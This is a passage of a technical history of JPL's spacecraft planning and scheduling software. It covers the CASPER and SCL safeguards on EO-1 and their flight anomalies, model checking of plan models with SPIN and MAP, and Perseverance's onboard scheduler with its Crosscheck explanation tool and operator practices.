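Chien and colleagues describe the safeguards as redundant, so that the satellite might still be safe if one layer failed. But the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. If an activity in the model required a resource, a certain state or a fixed order of steps, a program could write the matching check for SCL. For example, the recorder could hold only 63 files, so SCL checked for room before each recording started.

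Such a check is useful because the satellite's state may have changed since CASPER made the plan. It doesn't protect against a mistake in the model, because SCL would have the same mistake.

An example in Cichy and colleagues' paper illustrates the risk. They write, in both the text and their code comments, that Hyperion's cover must be open during a certain calibration. Yet the CASPER model and the SCL check generated from it both require the cover to be "closed". Either the code or the description must be wrong. The paper doesn't link this to any fault in flight, and the mistake may exist only in print. But comparing the model with the check wouldn't reveal it, because both contain the same requirement.

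### Faults in flight

By July 2005 the team had recorded about 25 anomalies and lost images because of four of them. JPL points out that many were minor and that ASE, which began as an experiment, wasn't tested as fully as software for permanent operations would be. Tran and colleagues say modelling errors were the most common type, ahead of software bugs, operators' mistakes and hardware faults. JPL's report describes 14 of the anomalies and classes six as software errors, five as modelling errors and three as operator errors, so these 14 don't reflect the overall pattern.

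Tran and colleagues describe four cases in detail. On 1 April 2004, ASE was to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, copy part of the image into memory and run two programs to classify it, one immediately and one an hour later. The copying worked, but a bug in the flight software's clock code made SCL treat it as failed. The first classification was already inside CASPER's commitment window, so CASPER couldn't remove it, but SCL blocked it because its records showed no copied image. CASPER had time to delete the second. The two layers thus handled the supposed failure together as intended. Tran and colleagues suggest that SCL should have checked more than one reading before treating the copying as failed.

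The second case, on 15 July 2004 (14 July in JPL's report), began with a mistake in SCL's model. A rule stopped SCL from switching on the satellite's transceiver until its current and voltage were at the right level, but these readings are meaningless until the transceiver is on. The downlink therefore never started. SCL also rejected the next command, which would have cleared the recorder, because the images were still on it. Operators then started the downlink by hand and recovered everything. Testing had missed the error because the testbed had no transceiver and its simulation held the current and voltage at their "on" values, so the check always passed. The team fixed the model by deleting the rule.

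On 31 January 2005, operators caused a problem when they made an unscheduled contact with the satellite and switched the transceiver on by hand. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to go only from off to on or from on to off. The next planned contact included a command to switch it on, which conflicted with the model because it was already on, so CASPER deleted the contact. The operators switched the transceiver off again when they had finished, which would have removed the conflict without any repair. But CASPER didn't restore the contact, because of the risk of adding a goal too close to its start time. Its early repair had therefore cancelled a contact that could have gone ahead. The team removed the rule about switching, having judged that this posed no risk to the satellite. They were also experimenting with a version of CASPER that would delay repairs until they were necessary, but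 didn't use it on EO-1.

The last of the four, on 26 February 2005, was another false alarm. After the satellite imaged Peru, SCL commanded the Advanced Land Imager's cover to close, detected no sign that it had done so and sent the command again. The cover had closed the first time, but the processor was so busy that SCL hadn't recorded the change. The second command did no harm. Tran and colleagues again recommend comparing two readings, though they hadn't yet found out why the processor was so busy.

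None of these four cases put the satellite in danger, so they are weak evidence of whether the layers could stop a hazardous command. Two other cases in JPL's report are more informative. In one, on 11 August 2004, ASE stopped the recorder a couple of seconds before the instruments had finished. SCL had a rule against this, but it let the command through because its information about the instruments was out of date. The team then changed CASPER's model so that the recorder would stop later.

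On 19 June 2005, CASPER tried to separate two overlapping observations and sent SCL an activity to open the instrument covers without the one to close them. It then sent an activity to turn the satellite back towards Earth. Turning with the covers open could expose the instruments to the sun, one of the hazards on the reviewers' list. SCL detected that the covers were open and closed them before turning the satellite. This is the best evidence that the layers worked, since CASPER had made a real error and SCL's check didn't depend on CASPER's plan being correct.

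Overlapping observations had already caused a worse failure on 21 February. When CASPER tried to separate two of them, it left the satellite in an abnormal state that conflicted with every later observation. CASPER then deleted those observations one after another, and the mission lost 11 images. JPL classes this failure and the one in June as modelling errors, but the team fixed them by patching CASPER's scheduling algorithm, which suggests that at least part of the fault lay in the planner.

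The February failure was also hard to diagnose. Operators noticed it only when the expected images didn't arrive, and at first nobody could tell why CASPER was deleting them. The team had to stop ASE and replay its data on the ground. Tran and colleagues had explained in their paper on the flight software that CASPER's routine status reports could hold at most 248 bytes. The reports recorded which conflict CASPER had tackled and what it had changed, but not the alternatives or the heuristics behind its choice.

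## Searching for unsafe plans and explaining plans to operators

JPL has built different tools to check before flight whether a planner's model could allow a dangerous plan, and to explain to operators during flight why the planner chose the plan it did. Operators need the explanations because even a safe model can produce plans they don't understand. EO-1's team, for example, wanted to know why CASPER kept deleting observations.

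In their preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) wrote that most errors in planning systems had turned out to be in the models, and that few tools existed for checking them. ASPEN can't check a model itself, because it stops once it has found one good plan, and the model may still allow bad ones.

### Translating a model for SPIN

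The usual way to test a model was to run ASPEN with various goals and inspect about 100 plans by hand. SPIN is a model checker for systems in which several processes run at once, and it reads descriptions written in a language called Promela. In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (2005), Smith, Holzmann and colleagues expressed a planner's model in Promela so that SPIN could check it. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (2008), Havelund, Groce and colleagues presented MAP, a program that translates AML into Promela automatically.

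MAP turns each activity into a process with two steps, a start and an end. A drilling activity, for example, can't start until the data buffer is free and empty and the battery holds enough power. The starting step reserves the buffer and subtracts the power, and the ending step releases the buffer and marks it as full. If the model requires one activity to end before another, the second process waits until the first has ended. If the model allows two ways to carry out an activity, SPIN can try both.

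SPIN then explores the orders in which these steps can happen. An order that meets all the conditions and reaches the goal is a plan, although it has no clock times. MAP drops details that can't affect the plan, such as the name of the hole the rover is drilling. It doesn't translate the C++ functions that some models use for calculations, so someone has to rewrite those by hand.

Havelund and colleagues generated plans with SPIN by having it check the statement that no plan exists. When SPIN finds that a statement is false, it prints the steps that lead to the counterexample. If the statement is "no execution ever completes an uplink", the counterexample is a way of completing one. The same method works for dangerous plans, though in that case the user hopes that SPIN finds none.

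### The drilling rover

Havelund and colleagues demonstrate this on a deliberately tiny model of a rover. Drilling uses 70 units of power and fills the data buffer. Sending the data to an orbiting spacecraft uses 30 units. Charging adds 25 units and must finish before the drilling does. The battery starts at 75 units, can hold 100 and must not fall below 10. The rover can either do all three activities or only charge.

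When SPIN was asked to prove that no uplink ever happens, it found a case where one took place before any drilling. The model required the uplink to reserve the buffer but not to check it for data. The rover couldn't have drilled afterwards, because all three activities would leave the battery at 75 + 25 − 70 − 30 = 0. SPIN didn't check for this because the statement was only about the uplink.

The team added rules that the buffer must be full before an uplink and becomes empty after it. SPIN then found no counterexample, which meant that the model no longer allowed any plan with an uplink, because the rover now had to drill first and didn't have enough power to both drill and uplink.

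The team raised the starting charge to 85 and the capacity to 110, and SPIN found a plan. The rover starts drilling, which takes the battery from 85 to 15. It charges to 40 before the drilling ends, then sends the data, which leaves exactly 10. The extra capacity matters only if the rover charges before it starts drilling, since that takes the battery to 110.

Finally, the team checked whether any plan still allowed an uplink without drilling first. SPIN found none, the result they wanted this time. The searches had exposed one missing rule and one limit that was too strict. ASPEN might also have failed to find a plan under the strict limit, but that wouldn't have proved that none existed.

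### The EO-1 model

The model of EO-1 was far larger, with well over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines of AML, roughly ten times as long as the one written before launch. MAP turned it into about 4,000 lines of Promela. The model's designers were worried that the satellite might read from its data recorder and write to it at the same time, so Havelund and colleagues checked that one property. SPIN found no violation in either of two searches:

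| States explored | Time on one processor | Time on eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

A state is a snapshot of every variable and process at one moment, so 2.5 billion states are not 2.5 billion plans. The search was also partial. To save memory, SPIN kept only a few bits for each state it had visited, so it could treat a new state as already visited and skip it. Havelund and colleagues conclude that unsafe plans are absent "with high probability", but they don't estimate how many states the model has, so that probability is hard to judge. They also looked for only one kind of unsafe plan.

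MAP leaves out times, durations, real numbers and priorities. For the recorder, leaving out time probably did little harm. Without timing information, SPIN explores some orders of events that the real timing would rule out, so it is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a clash. But many of EO-1's rules concern durations. MAP couldn't have checked Hyperion's 19-minute limit, for instance. Havelund and colleagues mention an earlier project that used UPPAAL, a model checker that handles time, to search plan models for similar clashes.

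Even a complete search would have covered only the model, not CASPER's scheduling algorithm, which MAP doesn't translate. The EO-1 team patched that algorithm to fix the failure that lost 11 images. Havelund and colleagues don't report that anyone used MAP to approve a model for flight, and by 2008 ASE had been running the satellite full time for about three years.

### Perseverance's scheduler and its relation to CASPER

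JPL's most detailed work on explaining plans is for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021. The mission has two schedulers with the same core algorithm. Copilot runs on the ground, and *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes it as part of daily operations from the start. The onboard planner took over the rover's schedule in October 2023.

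The Mars 2020 rover's onboard planner is a separate program from ASPEN and CASPER, although some of the same people worked on all three. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, built it on a library for predicting resources and states over time, which JPL first prototyped for a Europa flyby mission. They describe the library's timeline types as similar to those in the group's earlier papers. The planner shares this library with MEXEC, according to Gaines (2025) in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*. JPL staff proposed CASPER itself for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity in 2007, but it wasn't approved (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*).

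CASPER repairs a flawed plan, while Perseverance's scheduler builds a new schedule each time. It takes activities in order of priority and gives each one a start time. Within a run, it never moves or removes an activity it has already placed. If it can't find a valid time for an activity, it leaves the activity out.

This avoids most of the searching that made replanning from scratch slow in JPL's comet-lander test. Gaines reports that scheduling runs averaged 6 seconds in the first year, on a 133 MHz processor that the planner shares with about 90 other tasks. But the scheduler may miss a schedule that fits everything in, because it never goes back to change an earlier choice.

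### How Crosscheck explains a missing activity

Operators can usually tell why an activity is in the wrong place in the schedule, because they can see which rule is missing. It is harder to tell why an activity was left out. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a program that determines why activities are missing from Copilot's schedules.

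For each activity, the scheduler lists the times that satisfy each constraint, then looks for times that appear on every list. If no time does, Crosscheck looks for the smallest set of constraints that can't all hold at once. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. The number of groups could in theory be enormous, but in realistic plans Agrawal and colleagues never needed a group of more than three constraints.

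Suppose the rover has to photograph a rock between 13:00 and 13:30, but only after a drive that ends at 13:50. Each requirement can be met on its own, but no time satisfies both. Crosscheck would identify these two constraints, and the operator could allow a later photograph or schedule an earlier drive. One published example is of this kind.

The operator may also need to know which other activity kept the missing one out of the plan. Suppose the missing activity comes 40th in order of priority. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with only the first 20 activities and the missing one. If the missing activity now fits, Crosscheck tries the first 30 or so. If it doesn't, Crosscheck tries the first 10 or so. After five or six runs, it has found the activity that left no room.

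Some activities depend on others, which complicates this search. If an activity needs the drill to be stowed, it would fail in any trial that left out the activity that stows the drill. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

If the constraints leave some possible times, the scheduler checks whether the rover would have enough energy and could be awake and warm enough. When energy runs short, usually no single activity is responsible, so Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to that time, largest users first. In one example from an early morning on Mars, warming the arm and the parts needed for driving accounts for more than 90% of the energy listed. An operator could try moving some of this work to later in the day. But the list can mislead because it includes energy used before the battery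 was last full, which no longer matters.

The science planners who were to use Crosscheck tried it in weekly sessions. Agrawal and colleagues report that the planners could usually see what to change from its notes alone, but found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar and needed to know that Copilot works in order of priority. These are the developers' impressions, without success rates or a comparison group. Crosscheck gives more help than the display for Rosetta's ASPEN-based scheduler. That display showed each round of scheduling, but operators had to work out where an observation had lost its place in the schedule.

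Crosscheck can rely on repeated runs because the scheduler follows a fixed order. This would be harder with ASPEN, because of its random choices.

### Stating goals and reconstructing decisions

Crosscheck explains a schedule made on the ground. When the planner is on board, operators also have to work out what it did after they lost contact, and why. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports on a two-year JPL study of how operations would have to change.

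In the proposed process, scientists state goals, priorities and the conditions under which each goal applies, instead of writing timed commands. Software then simulates the plan many times, varying how long tasks take, how much power they use and what the spacecraft encounters. Operators see groups of similar outcomes and how likely each group is, then adjust the goals and repeat the process. Staff on Orbital Express inspected the alternatives one by one, but there would be too many simulations to do that here, so the software would have to sort the outcomes.

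Checking the results is also harder with an onboard planner. When a spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, operators can predict its condition and look for differences from the prediction. But a planner may respond to a small change in the battery's charge with a very different plan that is just as acceptable. It can also hide a fault by working around it. If a battery is weakening, for example, the only obvious sign might be that the spacecraft makes fewer observations.

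Castano and colleagues therefore want the spacecraft to send down compact snapshots of the planner's state. Software on the ground would use them to reconstruct what probably happened and find the simulations that match it most closely.

The team tested mock-ups of these tools in a multi-day exercise in which spacecraft operators managed an imaginary tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. Castano and colleagues say the operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions confidently. But they give no error rates, and people can be confident in a wrong explanation.

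Early user studies also suggested adding an "autonomy engineer", who would understand both the planner and traditional operations. Perseverance's team created a similar job for the transition to its onboard planner. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025), the job lasted about six months before other engineers took over its duties, as the team had intended.

### What Perseverance's operators use

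Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, describe the tools now in use. Crosscheck is still one of them. Several others deal with the fact that the rover may change its schedule after the plan leaves Earth:

- A simulator, SSim, runs real modules of the flight software on each plan before the team sends it. It can't match the flight exactly, because it has to rely on predicted temperatures and battery levels.
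- SP Dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day, using data from either the rover or the simulator.
- AutoRML makes a copy of the original plan with the times changed to match what the rover did. The next day's planners can start from this copy.

The rover makes an average of about 16 new schedules per sol (Martian day), and as many as 55. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes a diagnostic program that reruns the scheduling code from the conditions recorded in flight. This gives engineers a full trace of each step without the rover having to transmit it.

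JPL also used simulation to check an AI model that planned where Perseverance would drive, unlike the onboard planner, which schedules the rover's activities. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover completed two drives in December 2025 along routes chosen by the vision-capable model. According to R&D World, engineers first ran every route through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables.

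By 25 September 2025, the onboard planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 scheduling runs, according to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*. No anomaly had made the team go back to fixed sequences. Gaines counts five anomaly reports in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. Two of these involved lost activities, once because the planner failed to schedule an activity and once because the rover rejected a plan file.

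### Predictability against flexibility

Havelund and colleagues note that a tightly constrained model allows fewer plans, so engineers can test a larger share of them, but it leaves the planner less room to react. Perseverance's team faced this trade-off and started with tight constraints. At first, activities could run early or late but had to stay in order. The ground software enforced the order by adding constraints to every plan. Connell and colleagues say this extra work was worthwhile because it built trust and let the team test the planner in stages.

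Waldram reports that these constraints also kept the mission from benefiting fully from the planner, so removing them became the team's top priority. The planner could then reorder activities and add optional ones if the rover had time and energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that the rover completed 96% of the optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities it had been told to do. Part of this gain comes from the ground model being cautious. Hazelrig and colleagues say that it overestimates the rover's energy needs, so activities that seem not to fit often do.

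On sols 942 and 947, attempts to collect a rock sample failed, and the simpler version of the planner put the rover to sleep early each time. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* that this saved about 1,000 watt-hours and let the team try again the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

The team sometimes uses extra energy to make the outcome more predictable. If an activity needs heating and has less than 15 minutes of leeway, the ground software wakes the rover and starts the heating 20 minutes early. This makes the planner less likely to drop the activity because the heating took too long.

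The planner's choices can also look foolish to experienced operators, who might expect it to delay an activity until a warmer hour, when it would need less heating. Hazelrig and colleagues teach them that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as its constraints allow. Operators can then save energy by changing the permitted times themselves.

The team never switched on some of the planner's other abilities, such as extending an activity to use spare resources or pausing one during a radio pass. Waldram says they weren't useful enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing operations for them.
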